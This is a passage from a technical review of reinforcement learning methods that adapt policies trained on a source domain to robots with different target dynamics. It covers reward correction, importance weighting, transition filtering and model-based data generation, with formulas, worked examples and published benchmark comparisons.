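| Walker2d, medium | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

On Walker2d, uncorrected source data produced nearly all of the gain. In Hopper's medium-expert setting, uncorrected source data lowered performance, and DARA's correction turned that loss into a large gain. In Hopper's medium-replay setting, DARA recovered only a little of the performance lost by adding source data.

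DARA scored below uncorrected mixing in 3 of the 48 combinations of robot, data grade and algorithm (6%), by at most 0.3 points. It scored below target-only training in 10 (21%), by at most 5.9 points. A 5.9-point loss is modest, although several of the affected learners scored below 11 to begin with. These learners also had 100,000 target transitions (a tenth of a million-transition dataset), far more than the 5,000 that ODRL allows.

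### Importance weighting and H2O

The two classifiers also provide an *importance weight*,

ρ(s, a, s′) = P_tar(s′ | s, a) / P_src(s′ | s, a) = exp(Δr)

The transition in the earlier example has ρ = 1/6, so it would count one sixth as much as a transition that is equally likely in both domains. With exact weights, this removes the bias from the dynamics shift, because for any function f of the next state,

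E_src[ρ f(s′)] = E_tar[f(s′)]

The disadvantage of weighting is that it can make estimates noisy. Suppose a foot slips on 1 in 100 steps in the source domain but on half of all steps in the target domain. In a sample of 100 source transitions with one slip, the slip receives a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 99 transitions receives about 0.5. Half of the total weight then rests on one recording, so the estimate is wrong if that recording is unusual. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σρ)²/Σρ², the 100 transitions carry about as much information as 4 equally weighted ones.

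In 2022, Niu, Sharma and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, built importance weighting into a method called H2O. It combines a fixed target dataset with an online simulator, the online–offline case. Apart from constant factors, H2O trains Q by minimising

α_c [ log Σ ω(s, a) exp Q(s, a) − E_tar[Q(s, a)] ] + E_tar[(Q − y)²] + E_src[ρ (Q − y)²]

Here y is the Bellman target. The last two terms are the squared errors on target and source data, with the source errors weighted by ρ. The bracket comes from conservative Q-learning. Its first part is a soft maximum of the Q-values on simulated data, weighted by ω, which is larger where the dynamics gap is larger. Niu and colleagues explain that minimising the bracket lowers Q on simulated samples with a high dynamics gap and raises it on real data.

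H2O thus limits the influence of source data in two ways. The weight ρ reduces the effect of an implausible next state on the value estimate, and the bracket discourages actions that lead to a large mismatch. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) describes the coefficient α_c as the strength of the penalty against overestimated values. An engineer can raise α_c to make the policy more cautious, whereas the classifiers determine ρ.

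*H2O+* (2023), a proposed successor to H2O, criticises H2O's conservative penalty as excessive because it produces values that are too low, which a learner must first unlearn if it continues training online. It also describes the explicit estimate of the dynamics gap as computationally demanding and prone to error.

Experimental results differ on whether the ratio works better as a weight or, in logarithmic form, as a reward correction. Eysenbach and colleagues found importance weighting considerably worse than DARC on their tasks, and attributed this to numerical instability. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested different shifts: a joint broken in the source domain instead of the target, and a target domain with 1.5 times the gravity. Weighting SAC's training losses by ρ beat DARC in seven of eight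 settings (four robots, each under both shifts). The weights had to be clipped to a fixed range, here 0.01 to 100, because a much wider range made training erratic and a narrow one discarded information about the shift.

### DARC's guarantee and its assumptions

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC is near-optimal in the target domain under two assumptions. The *support assumption* requires that the source domain can produce every transition that is possible in the target domain:

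P_tar(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P_src(s′ | s, a) > 0

The source may allow extra transitions, since DARC can penalise those. The second assumption is that the best target policy π* also does well in the source domain, with a similar return in both. The best source policy may still be useless in the target domain. The guarantee is then

J_tar(π_DARC) ≥ J_tar(π*) − 4 R_max √(ε/2)

J_tar is the expected return in the target domain, including the entropy bonus, and R_max here is the largest return of any trajectory. The number ε is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the source and target dynamics, summed over the steps of an episode.

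If ε = 0.02, the theorem allows DARC to fall short of the best policy by up to 0.4 R_max. If ε = 0.125, the allowed shortfall is R_max, so the theorem guarantees nothing when returns cannot be negative. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, ε = 0.125 is an average divergence of only 0.000125 per step. The theorem describes the conditions that favour DARC, but its guarantee is weak for long tasks.

The proof also uses a stronger condition than the second assumption as stated, namely that π* belongs to a set of policies whose transitions are nearly as likely in the target domain as in the source. Equal returns in the two domains do not ensure this, because a robot can earn the same reward with different movements in each.

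Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main limitation is that the source dynamics must be random enough. Normally distributed next states illustrate why. If both domains have the same standard deviation σ and their means are a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2σ². For a shift of 1 centimetre, it is 0.5 when σ is 1 centimetre and 50 when σ is 1 millimetre. Without any randomness, it is infinite however small the shift, so the exact correction would penalise a nearly correct transition as severely as a completely wrong one. Eysenbach and colleagues recommend adding noise to the source dynamics or combining several source environments.

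This limitation also matters for DARA, because Liu and colleagues derive the method assuming deterministic dynamics. An exact log ratio would then be either zero or infinite. DARA produces graded penalties only because its classifiers are imperfect and give similar outputs for neighbouring states. MuJoCo is also deterministic, so on ODRL's locomotion tasks the size of a classifier-based correction depends on how smooth the classifiers are as well as on the dynamics.

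### When the source cannot produce a target transition

Suppose a joint is locked in the source domain but works in the target domain. The best target gait uses the joint, but the joint never moves in the source transitions. DARC cannot learn this gait because it trains its policy only on source transitions, and correcting their rewards does not add the missing transitions. Importance weighting fails for the same reason, since ρ would have to be infinite for a next state that never appears in the source data.

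Small violations of the support assumption may do no harm. In the obstacle task, the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in the target domain, which violates the assumption, but DARC still learned a good policy. The policy only had to avoid the obstacle, which does not depend on exactly how the robot would bounce.

Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, proposed a method for larger violations. They show that missing support adds a separate term to the bound on the difference in return. This term grows with the probability that the target dynamics lead to states the source cannot reach, and with the value of those states. Their method, DADS, has three steps:

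1. It samples source transitions with probability proportional to ρ^(1/(1+μ)). For ρ = 1/6, the relative weight is 0.17 with μ = 0, 0.41 with μ = 1 and 0.70 with μ = 4. The constant μ therefore controls how freely DADS uses source transitions that look implausible in the target domain.
2. It blends each sampled source transition with a randomly chosen target transition: x_mix = λx_src + (1 − λ)x_tar. This procedure, called *MixUp*, averages the states, actions, rewards and next states. Most values of λ lie near 0 or 1, so a blend usually stays close to one of the originals.
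3. It trains a second pair of classifiers on the modified source data and adds a DARC correction to the rewards.

MixUp can produce next states outside the source's range, but the average of two possible transitions may be impossible. If a robot can step around an obstacle on either side, the average of the two steps leads into it. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge this risk and sample plausible source transitions first to reduce it.

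The DADS experiments used four robots and added random noise to the next state, from ranges that overlapped only partly between the domains. They covered three degrees of overlap, with five seeds. DARC and importance weighting lost much of their performance as the overlap shrank. DADS beat a policy trained in the source domain and then fine-tuned in the target domain in 9 of 12 settings, but did worse than fine-tuning on HalfCheetah with the smallest overlap. It also beat a policy trained only on the target steps in 6 of the 12 settings. On Walker2d, μ worked best between 2/3 and 1, and performance fell sharply at μ = 0 because the samples became too uniform for blending.

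The noise in these experiments was small, within a few hundredths of a unit for Walker2d, so the source lacked only slightly displaced next states. The experiments therefore do not show whether blending could supply a whole manoeuvre missing from the source, such as the use of a locked joint.

### When success in the source does not carry over

The second assumption held in most of the original DARC experiments because a robot joint was broken in the target domain. The best target policy does not depend on that joint, so it works equally well on the intact source robot. Guo and colleagues point out that DARC learned to send almost no command to the joint, so the robot moved in much the same way in both domains.

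They then broke the joint in the source domain instead. The best policy for the intact target robot now fails in the source, because it needs a joint that does not move there. In this setting, DARC's return fell by about 40% on average when they moved the policy from source to target. Changed gravity had a larger effect. These are the average returns when gravity is 1.5 times as strong in the target domain:

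| Robot | DARC in source | DARC in target | DARAIL in target | Best policy in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher (a robot arm; nearer zero is better) | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARC's Walker2d policy lost 94% of its return when transferred to the target domain. Its source return was close to the best possible target return, so an engineer who looked only at the source results would have expected the transfer to succeed.

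Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to DARC's objective, which makes the policy's source-domain trajectories resemble good target trajectories. The same actions then lead to different states in the target domain. In the broken-source case, the policy may send any command to the broken joint without consequence, but that command does harm in the target domain, where the joint works.

The violated assumption explains why DARC misses the best target policy, but not the whole drop in return. According to DARC's theory, a policy whose transitions are about equally likely in both domains should earn similar returns in both, even if it is far from optimal. An exact correction would penalise commands to the dead joint, because that joint would have moved on the target robot. The large drops therefore suggest that the classifiers were inaccurate or that the penalties were too small for the scale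 of the rewards.

The proposed remedy, DARAIL, adds *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. DARC first trains a policy in the source domain, and that policy's trajectories become the demonstrations. A second policy then learns to produce the same sequences of states under the target dynamics. It copies states instead of actions because copying the actions would reproduce the DARC policy and its losses.

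A third network, the *discriminator*, judges each pair of successive states. Its output D is the probability that the pair came from the new policy and not from a demonstration, so −log D is large when the behaviour looks like a demonstration. Target steps are scarce, so DARAIL practises in the source domain and uses the importance weight ρ to account for the shift. Its reward can be written as

R = (1 − ρ)(−log D) + ρ r

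When ρ = 1, the next state is equally plausible in both domains and the policy receives the ordinary reward. When ρ is near 0, the policy receives almost only the imitation reward. Clipping ρ to a range limits how far the reward can move in either direction. Guo and colleagues found that DARAIL is less sensitive to this range than plain importance weighting is.

DARAIL takes one target step per 100 source steps, in addition to the target steps DARC needs. The extra target data do not explain its advantage over DARC. On the broken-source HalfCheetah, raising DARC's target budget from 20,000 to 50,000 steps barely changed its return, which went from 4,133 to 4,037.

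Across five shifts and four robots, DARAIL scored below DARC in the target domain in 2 of 20 settings. The larger loss was on Ant with half the gravity, where DARAIL's return was 990 and DARC's was 2,058. DARC had earned only 348 there in the source domain, so DARAIL imitated poor demonstrations. Guo and colleagues also made the broken-source tests for Ant and Walker2d milder by disabling the joint 80% of the time, because DARC could not provide good demonstrations when the joint never worked. Each method's published average on Ant is the same for 1.5 times the gravity as for half the density, although the best target returns differ, so one pair of averages is probably a copying error.

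### PAR: measuring mismatch without a probability ratio

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, replace the two classifiers with a prediction. Their method, PAR, trains two networks on target data only. The first, f, converts a state into a list of numbers called its *representation*. The second, g, takes the representation of the current state and the action, and predicts the representation of the next state. PAR then applies both networks to each source transition and changes its reward to

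r − β ‖g(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖²

If the networks predict (0.2, 0.5) and the recorded next state has the representation (0.8, 0.1), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With β = 1, the reward drops by 0.52. Real representations have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The penalty grows gradually with the distance between the predicted and the recorded next state, so it stays finite when the dynamics are deterministic, which avoids the main difficulty of DARC's log ratio. However, PAR has no equivalent of DARC's second classifier. If the target data contain no similar state and action, the prediction may be poor even where the two domains agree, and PAR then penalises a correct source transition. This risk is greatest in situations that the target data do not cover, where source data would be most useful.

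Unlike DARC, PAR trains its policy on equal batches from both domains, so its source weight is one half. Its coefficient β controls the reliance on source data, and β = 0 removes the penalty, leaving source rewards uncorrected. Lyu and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 2 on two tasks, and the best value depended on the task. Removing the penalty usually lowered the final return, clearly on HalfCheetah, while too large a β lowered it on Walker2d. They list having to choose β by hand as a limitation.

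The first PAR experiment used four robots, each with one joint restriction and one change of body shape, giving eight settings. PAR trained on a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, with five seeds. In all eight settings it beat SAC trained on the same number of target steps, so its average results show no negative transfer. It was the best method in six. The penalties recorded on two tasks may explain why PAR outperformed DARC. PAR's penalty started high and settled at a small value on both tasks, whereas DARC's fell to about zero on HalfCheetah and grew large on Walker2d.

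With stored source data, PAR adds a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. It was best in 17 of 24 settings, but the results were uneven. On HalfCheetah with shortened thighs and medium-expert source data, PAR returned 10,517, while the next best method returned 2,740. On Walker2d with a shortened right thigh and medium-replay data, PAR returned 1,249, while H2O returned 4,254. Lyu and colleagues suggest that PAR has difficulty with very diverse source data. In a 2026 comparison described below, PAR's results stayed close to those of uncorrected mixing. Setting β too small for the reward scale would also produce this result.

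## How do methods choose which source transitions to keep?

Reward-correction methods train on every source transition, however implausible its next state. Selection methods score source transitions and exclude the low-scoring ones from some or all of the learning. Excluding a transition keeps any wrong next state out of the Bellman target, but the learner also loses any useful information in that transition.

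### Selecting by similarity

IGDF, OTDF and BOSA (2024–2025) keep source transitions that appear consistent with the target dynamics. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) restate all three methods in a common notation and compare them in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*.

IGDF uses *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to pick a true example out of a set of false ones. It takes a state and action from the target data, and mixes the next state that really followed with next states from the source data. The network produces a score h and minimises

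−log [ h(s, a, s′_tar) / Σ h(s, a, s′) ]

where the sum runs over the true next state and the false ones. If the true next state scores 6 and three false ones score 1, 2 and 1, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. After training, IGDF ranks the source transitions in each batch by h, keeps those above a cut-off, and multiplies their squared errors by h when it fits Q.

The false next states can come from anywhere in the source data, so many of them show the robot in a completely different posture. The network can recognise these as false without learning what a small change in friction does. Published comparisons also report different cut-offs for IGDF. Qiao and colleagues list a selection ratio of 25%, while *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists 75%. If both figures are the share kept, the first version discards three times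 as much source data as the second.

OTDF compares whole transitions (s, a, s′) using *optimal transport*, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total difference between matched points. Every source transition must send its share of the total weight to target transitions, and every target transition must receive its share. The more a source transition differs from its matches, the lower its score. OTDF rejects the lowest-scoring 20% and gives the remaining transitions weights that decrease as this difference grows.

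Because the matching is collective, a transition's score depends on the rest of the dataset. Suppose there are two source transitions, A and B, and two target transitions, 1 and 2, with these costs:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Source B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Matching A to 1 and B to 2 gives a total distance of 1.0, while matching A to 2 and B to 1 gives 0.8. Optimal transport therefore uses the second matching, and A gets a worse score than B even though A is closer to its nearest target transition than B is to its own.

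OTDF also trains a network to imitate the actions in the target data, and penalises the policy for choosing actions to which this network assigns low probability. This *dataset constraint* applies regardless of which source transitions pass the filter.

BOSA estimates the target dynamics with an ensemble of five networks, and accepts a transition only if the estimated likelihood P̂_tar(s′ | s, a) exceeds a fixed threshold ε, set to 0.01 in these comparisons. It fits Q by minimising a loss of the form

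E_src[Q(s, a)] + E_src+tar[ 1(P̂_tar(s′ | s, a) > ε) (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a coefficient sets the strength of the first term. A second support constraint keeps the policy close to actions that are common in the combined data.

The three methods treat rejected data differently. BOSA's first term lowers Q for every source state and action. The squared error pulls Q back towards the Bellman target, but only for accepted transitions. BOSA therefore ignores a rejected transition and also discourages its action. This is useful if the action is a shortcut that fails in the target domain, but harmful if the action is good and the target data contain nothing like it.

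When IGDF and OTDF reject a source transition, they exclude it only from the fit of Q. Qiao and colleagues extend both methods by changing only the scoring, and in their pseudocode the state value V and the policy still learn from all sampled source states and actions. For a rejected transition, V and the policy therefore rely on a value Q(s, a) that the learner may never have fitted, a problem IQL was designed to avoid.

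Three later papers tested these filters against pooled training with IQL. The table gives average normalised scores, calculated from the published totals. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* did not test IGDF.

| Method | Qiao and colleagues, 20 kinematic settings, a tenth of the usual target data | The same settings, 5,000 target transitions | *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation*, 32 gravity and friction settings | *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup*, 12 locomotion settings |
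|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled IQL | 47.5 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| BOSA | 42.6 | 8.5 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| IGDF | 50.1 | 10.9 | 28.7 | – |
| OTDF | 49.3 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 35.4 |

BOSA scored below pooled training in every comparison, and IGDF never beat pooled training by more than 2.6 points. OTDF gained between 1.8 and 8.2 points, perhaps partly because of its policy constraint. All these figures come from papers that proposed a competing method.

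### Selecting by value

A source transition with the wrong next state does little harm if that state has nearly the same value as the correct one. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced VGDF, a method based on this fact. VGDF is designed for learners that can act in the target domain during training.

In the first example, an agent has to leave a room and reach a goal in a grid world. At four positions, an action leads to different next states in the two domains, but these states have similar values. DARC penalised the mismatched transitions so heavily that its agent stayed in the room. VGDF kept them, and its agent reached the goal.

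To score a source transition, VGDF needs the next state that the same action would have produced in the target domain. It estimates this in four steps:

1. Several networks learn the target dynamics from target transitions.
2. Each network predicts a next state for the source state and action, and the current Q-function estimates its value.
3. VGDF fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how likely the value of the recorded source next state is under it.
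4. It keeps the 25% of source transitions in each batch with the highest likelihood, and leaves the rest out of the Q update.

Suppose the predicted values have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. A recorded next state with a value of 14 has a likelihood of 0.088, and one with a value of 50 has a likelihood of almost zero. If the networks' predictions vary more, so that the standard deviation is 20, the likelihood for a value of 14 drops to 0.020, although it is just as close to the mean. VGDF therefore tends to reject transitions where the target data are too sparse for the networks to make similar predictions.

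The main experiment covered eight settings, a kinematic shift and a morphology shift for each of four robots, and used a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. VGDF matched or beat a policy trained on a million target steps in four of the eight settings. Fine-tuning a source-trained policy in the target domain beat VGDF in two of the eight. With a fixed source dataset and an added term for imitating recorded actions, VGDF did best in four of six settings and H2O in the other two. On Hopper with short feet, VGDF's return was 3,060 and H2O's was 868, while on HalfCheetah with a broken back thigh, VGDF's was 4,834 and H2O's was 5,761.

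VGDF worked well when it kept up to about half of each source batch. Removing the filter gave excellent results under kinematic shifts but failed under morphology shifts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the kinematic shifts were milder. But on Ant, their measure of value mismatch was larger for the kinematic shift than for the morphology shift. So it would have been hard to predict from the type of shift, or from this measure, whether the learner needed a filter.

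### Accurate recordings of poor behaviour

VGDF measures dynamics mismatch as a difference in value, but a source transition can match the target dynamics perfectly and still come from useless behaviour. Qiao and colleagues built an experiment to separate dynamics match from behaviour quality. The target domain was the ordinary Hopper, with a tenth of the usual medium-quality dataset. Half of the million source transitions came from a robot moving at random in the same environment, so their dynamics matched exactly. The other half came from an expert controlling a Hopper with a larger head.

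IGDF and a new method, DVDF, each kept 25% of a source dataset that mixed random transitions, whose dynamics matched the target's, with expert transitions from a slightly different robot. IGDF kept only random transitions and scored 39, while DVDF kept both kinds and scored 67. Selecting by the quality of the behaviour alone kept mostly expert transitions and scored between the two. IGDF had correctly identified the matching transitions, which were in effect extra target data, but they helped the learner less than the expert transitions did.

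DVDF measures the quality of an action by its *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It estimates the advantage by training an offline learner on the source data before the main training begins. Its score is

g = λh + (1 − λ)A

where A is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, h is a dynamics score such as IGDF's, and λ = 0.7. DVDF keeps the half of each batch with the highest g. Suppose h is also on a scale from 0 to 1, a well-matched random transition has h = 0.9 and A = 0.1, and a less well-matched expert transition has h = 0.6 and A = 0.9. Their combined scores are 0.66 and 0.69, so the expert transition ranks higher. By dynamics alone it would rank lower.

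Earlier theoretical bounds limit how much a policy's return changes between domains, but a bad policy can earn the same low return in both. Qiao and colleagues instead bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best target policy. Their bound has three terms: the difference in dynamics, how far the learned policy falls short in the source domain of the best policy that the source data support, and how far that data-supported policy falls short of the best source policy. The dynamics term is the largest difference between the two environments at any state and action. Filtering a dataset cannot change this term, so the bound shows why the behaviour in the source data matters but does not prove that this particular filter works.

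Another limitation is that DVDF estimates the advantage entirely under the source dynamics. The earlier shortcut therefore has a high advantage, even though it works only in the source domain. Only the dynamics score can count against it, and a λ low enough to admit useful expert data may also admit the shortcut.

Across the 20 kinematic settings with a tenth of the usual target data, DVDF raised IGDF's average score from 50.1 to 58.2 and OTDF's from 49.3 to 58.6. It improved on IGDF in 16 settings, with the largest gain on Hopper with medium-expert data, from 11.6 to 60.2. The two largest losses were 14.1 points on Ant with medium-replay data and 9.7 points on Hopper with random data. In both settings, the source contained little or no expert behaviour to select.

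DVDF and IGDF differ in how much source data they kept as well as in how they chose it, since IGDF kept 25% and DVDF kept 50%. DVDF did worse when it kept 25%, so some of its advantage over IGDF may come from keeping more data. Keeping more data cannot explain DVDF's gain over OTDF, which kept 80%, or the result of the Hopper experiment, in which both methods kept 25%.

### Filtering by region

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents LoDADA, a method that clusters the data to detect mismatches that affect only some situations. It groups the target transitions by their next states, usually into 30 or 50 clusters, and assigns each source transition to the cluster with the nearest centre. It discards source transitions that are too far from every centre.

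Within a cluster, the next states are similar, so LoDADA compares the states and actions that led to them. If a robot reaches the same posture after a gentle push in one domain and a hard push in the other, the dynamics probably differ. A classifier D estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the target data. With a fraction A of target samples in the cluster, the estimated mismatch of a source transition is

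d = log [ A(1 − D) / ((1 − A)D) ]

In a cluster with 10% target samples, a classifier output of 0.1 gives d = 0, because the pair is equally typical of both domains. An output of 0.02 gives d ≈ 1.7. The average of d over the cluster's source transitions estimates the KL divergence between the domains in that region.

LoDADA then sorts the clusters into three equal groups by this average. It keeps 90% of the source transitions in the best-matched group, 80% in the middle group and 70% in the worst, choosing those with the lowest d. It discards the rest and gives less weight to kept transitions with high d. LoDADA also uses a constraint like OTDF's to keep the policy close to the target data.

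The estimate assumes that, within a cluster, differences between state-action pairs reflect the dynamics, but they can also reflect behaviour. If one operator always pushed hard and the other gently, the classifier could separate the datasets even if the two environments were identical. DARC uses its second classifier to remove this effect, but LoDADA has no equivalent.

LoDADA averaged 37.7 over the 32 gravity and friction settings, compared with 32.7 for the next best method, which also generates data, and 28.0 for pooled IQL. Over 16 morphology settings, it averaged 37.4, compared with 28.2 for OTDF, the next best method. In another experiment, which added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, LoDADA averaged 39.3 and OTDF 30.4. This test suited LoDADA unusually well because the experimenters defined the regions by clustering the next states, which is also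 LoDADA's first step.

The clusters and classifiers account for only part of these gains. Across eight settings, replacing the classifier score with a plain distance lowered the average from 39.6 to 37.3, and more than two thirds of that drop came from a single setting, Ant with a tenth of the gravity. Removing the policy constraint had a larger effect, lowering the average to 36.1.

LoDADA's results also depend on its number of clusters and the strength of its constraint, which vary between tasks and which an offline user could not easily choose. On four hand-manipulation tasks, using 30 clusters for every task gave an average of 37.7, and using 50 gave 39.2. Picking the better of the two for each task gives 42.5, but this requires testing the policies in the target domain.

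### Comparing Bellman targets

VGDF selects by value while the learner interacts with the target domain. TABB, the method in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar criterion to two fixed datasets. A network predicts the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ that the target domain would have produced for a source state and action. TABB then calculates the *target Bellman mismatch*,

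TBM = | (r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′)) |

If both rewards are 1 and the recorded next state is worth 50 while the predicted one is worth 12, the mismatch is |50.5 − 12.88| ≈ 37.6. TABB calculates both values with the same value function V, trained only on target data, so the mismatch does not include differences between two value functions. V takes learned representations of the states as input. Because target data are scarce, TABB first trains the representations and the predictor on both datasets, then fine-tunes the predictor on target data alone.

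TABB weights every transition in a batch rather than rejecting any outright. Each transition's weight is exp(−TBM) divided by the sum of exp(−TBM) over the batch. Three transitions with mismatches of 0, 1 and 5 receive weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the last is almost excluded. If all rewards and values were ten times smaller, the mismatches would be 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weights would be 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. How strictly TABB filters therefore depends on the reward scale, as does the strength of DARC's penalty.

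TABB uses source transitions only to fit Q. It fits V and the policy to target data alone, so the policy never imitates a source action.

TABB had the best average in nine of 12 locomotion settings. Its overall average was 48.7, compared with 37.6 for MOBODY, which generates target data, and 27.2 for pooled IQL. In eight hand-manipulation settings, TABB averaged 56.7 and MOBODY averaged 41.7.

An ablation suggests that the weighting is not the main reason for these results. Keeping TABB's weights but also training the policy on source actions lowered the score from 41.7 to 9.3 on HalfCheetah with a restricted joint, where pooled IQL scored 12.3, and from 64.6 to 23.4 on Hopper with a kinematic shift, where pooled IQL scored 58.7. The version without TBM was pooled IQL, so it removed both the weighting and the target-only policy training. The paper does not test uniform source weights with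 a target-only policy, which would have shown how much the weighting contributes.

### A filter learned from scarce data

All these methods compare source transitions with target data, which are scarce. IGDF learns its score only on state-action pairs from the target data, perhaps 5,000 of them, and applies it to a million source transitions. OTDF gives a source transition a low score if no target transition resembles it, even if its dynamics match the target's. TABB needs accurate predictions for actions that the target data may not contain. DVDF's advantage estimate avoids this problem because it comes from the larger source dataset, but its dynamics score is still affected.

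TABB's own theory expresses this dependence. If the predicted rewards and next-state representations are within ε of the correct ones, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the target Bellman error is at most

TBM + (1 + γL)ε

With γ = 0.99, L = 50 and ε = 0.1, a transition with a measured mismatch of zero could still have an error of about 5. The bound also treats V as given, although V comes from the same few target transitions.

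To check TABB's mismatch score directly, the experimenters took 10,000 source transitions, repeated each action from the same state in the target environment, and calculated the Bellman error from the actual outcome. On Hopper with a changed body and Walker2d with a restricted joint, this error rose with the mismatch score. OTDF's transport distance was a worse guide to the error. On Walker2d, the transitions farthest from the target data by this measure had smaller errors than the closest ones. The check tested the predicted outcomes against real ones, but it still used a learned value function to calculate the error.

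LoDADA's classifiers have even less to learn from, because they divide the target data among the clusters. In six clusters that *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation* examined, the number of target transitions ranged from 59 to 251, and the cluster with 59 had 82,304 source transitions. The paper treats early convergence and low training losses, between 0.02 and 0.17, as signs of stability. A classifier that could not distinguish the domains would have a loss of about 0.69 per sample on balanced batches, so these classifiers separated their training data almost perfectly. That could mean they found a real difference between the domains, but it could also mean they memorised their few target transitions.

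The filter is only one possible reason scores fall when target data is reduced. In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, cutting the target data from a tenth of the usual dataset to 5,000 transitions lowered IGDF's average score by 39.2 points and that of pooled IQL, which has no filter, by 38.8. IGDF's small advantage therefore barely changed, and its loss came almost entirely from having less target data to learn from.

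LoDADA's average score over eight settings fell from 39.6 with 5,000 medium-quality target transitions to 36.7 with 2,500 and 29.7 with 500. With 5,000 random transitions it was 20.0, lower than with 500 medium-quality ones. Poor target data also damage the policy constraint, which then pulls the robot towards random movements, so these scores don't measure the filter alone. With small target datasets, the experimenters had to adjust the filter's distance limit to stop the first step from removing all the source data.

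### The cost of each kind of mistake

A filter can keep a misleading transition or reject a useful one. Suppose a source recording shows the earlier shortcut, which pays 10 if the dynamics agree and −20 if they do not, while the safe action pays 1. Rejecting the recording costs 9 points in the first case, and keeping it costs 21 in the second. With a probability p that the dynamics agree, keeping it is better only if

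10p − 20(1 − p) > 1

which means p > 0.7. If a failed shortcut paid 0 instead of −20, the threshold would be only 0.1. The right degree of caution therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability.

Most of these filters cannot adjust their caution in this way. VGDF keeps a quarter of each batch even if every transition in it is misleading, and rejects three quarters even if all are accurate. TABB's weights add up to one in every batch, so a uniformly bad batch has as much total weight as a good one. BOSA's fixed threshold can accept or reject a whole batch, but it doesn't account for the consequences of errors. VGDF and TABB account for the size of the value error but not its direction, so they treat a next state valued 20 points too high the same as one valued 20 points too low, although overestimates usually do more harm.

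Rejecting useful data can be just as expensive if, for example, only the source recordings show how to recover from a stumble.

The AntMaze results in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation* show that a filter can waste useful data. Across six mazes and two source datasets, pooled IQL reached the goal in 63.6% of attempts on average, compared with 59.5% for IGDF, 59.6% for OTDF and 29.2% for BOSA. LoDADA averaged 67.9%, but on the first maze with one of the source datasets it succeeded in 52.8% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for pooled IQL. Many of the rejected transitions were probably correct for the target maze, because a step recorded away from a changed wall is accurate in both mazes.

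## How do methods generate new target data from source data?

A filter can keep only recorded transitions, which is a problem if the best behaviour in the target domain depends on the dynamics that differ between the domains. If the target domain has a tenth of the usual gravity, for example, the fastest gait may consist of long leaps, but a robot recorded under normal gravity never stays in the air that long. The source transitions that best match the target are those in which gravity matters least, so a policy trained on them may learn to shuffle along the ground rather than leap.

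*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering and reward correction both train the policy mostly where the two domains agree, so they fail when the shift is large or the best trajectories lie elsewhere. It instead uses source data to help construct target transitions that nobody recorded.

### Learning a shared model of movement

MOBODY starts from the observation that two robots may need different actions to make the same movement. A motor command of 0.5 might swing the source robot's leg by 10 degrees, while the target robot, which has a heavier leg, needs a command of 0.8. The method therefore learns one shared model of movement and a separate model of each robot's commands. For the target domain, it predicts the next state in three steps:

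z = φ(s), z′ = z + ψ_tar(z, a), ŝ′ = f(z′)

The network φ turns the state into 16 numbers, ψ_tar calculates how the action changes them, and f predicts the next state from the result. The source domain has its own action encoder, ψ_src, but shares φ and f. The model can therefore learn how the robot's body moves from a million source transitions, and it needs the 5,000 target transitions mainly to learn what each command does.

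Training adjusts the networks so that ŝ′ matches the recorded next state and z′ matches that state's encoding, φ(s′). A third loss trains f(φ(s)) to reproduce s, because a movement of zero should leave the robot where it is. Since ψ_tar receives both the state and the action, it can in principle represent changes that no action could undo, such as a slower fall, but it must learn them from the scarce target data.

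MOBODY then generates *rollouts*, short sequences of predicted transitions. Each rollout starts from a recorded state in either dataset and follows the current policy for one to three steps. Seven copies of the model make each prediction, and MOBODY penalizes their disagreement u by reducing the predicted reward r̂ to r̂ − βu. If r̂ = 2, u = 0.3 and β = 5, the reward drops to 0.5. The learner trains on these rollouts, the target data, and source data with rewards corrected by DARA's method. DARA's correction changes only the rewards, so uncorrected source next states still enter the learner's Bellman targets.

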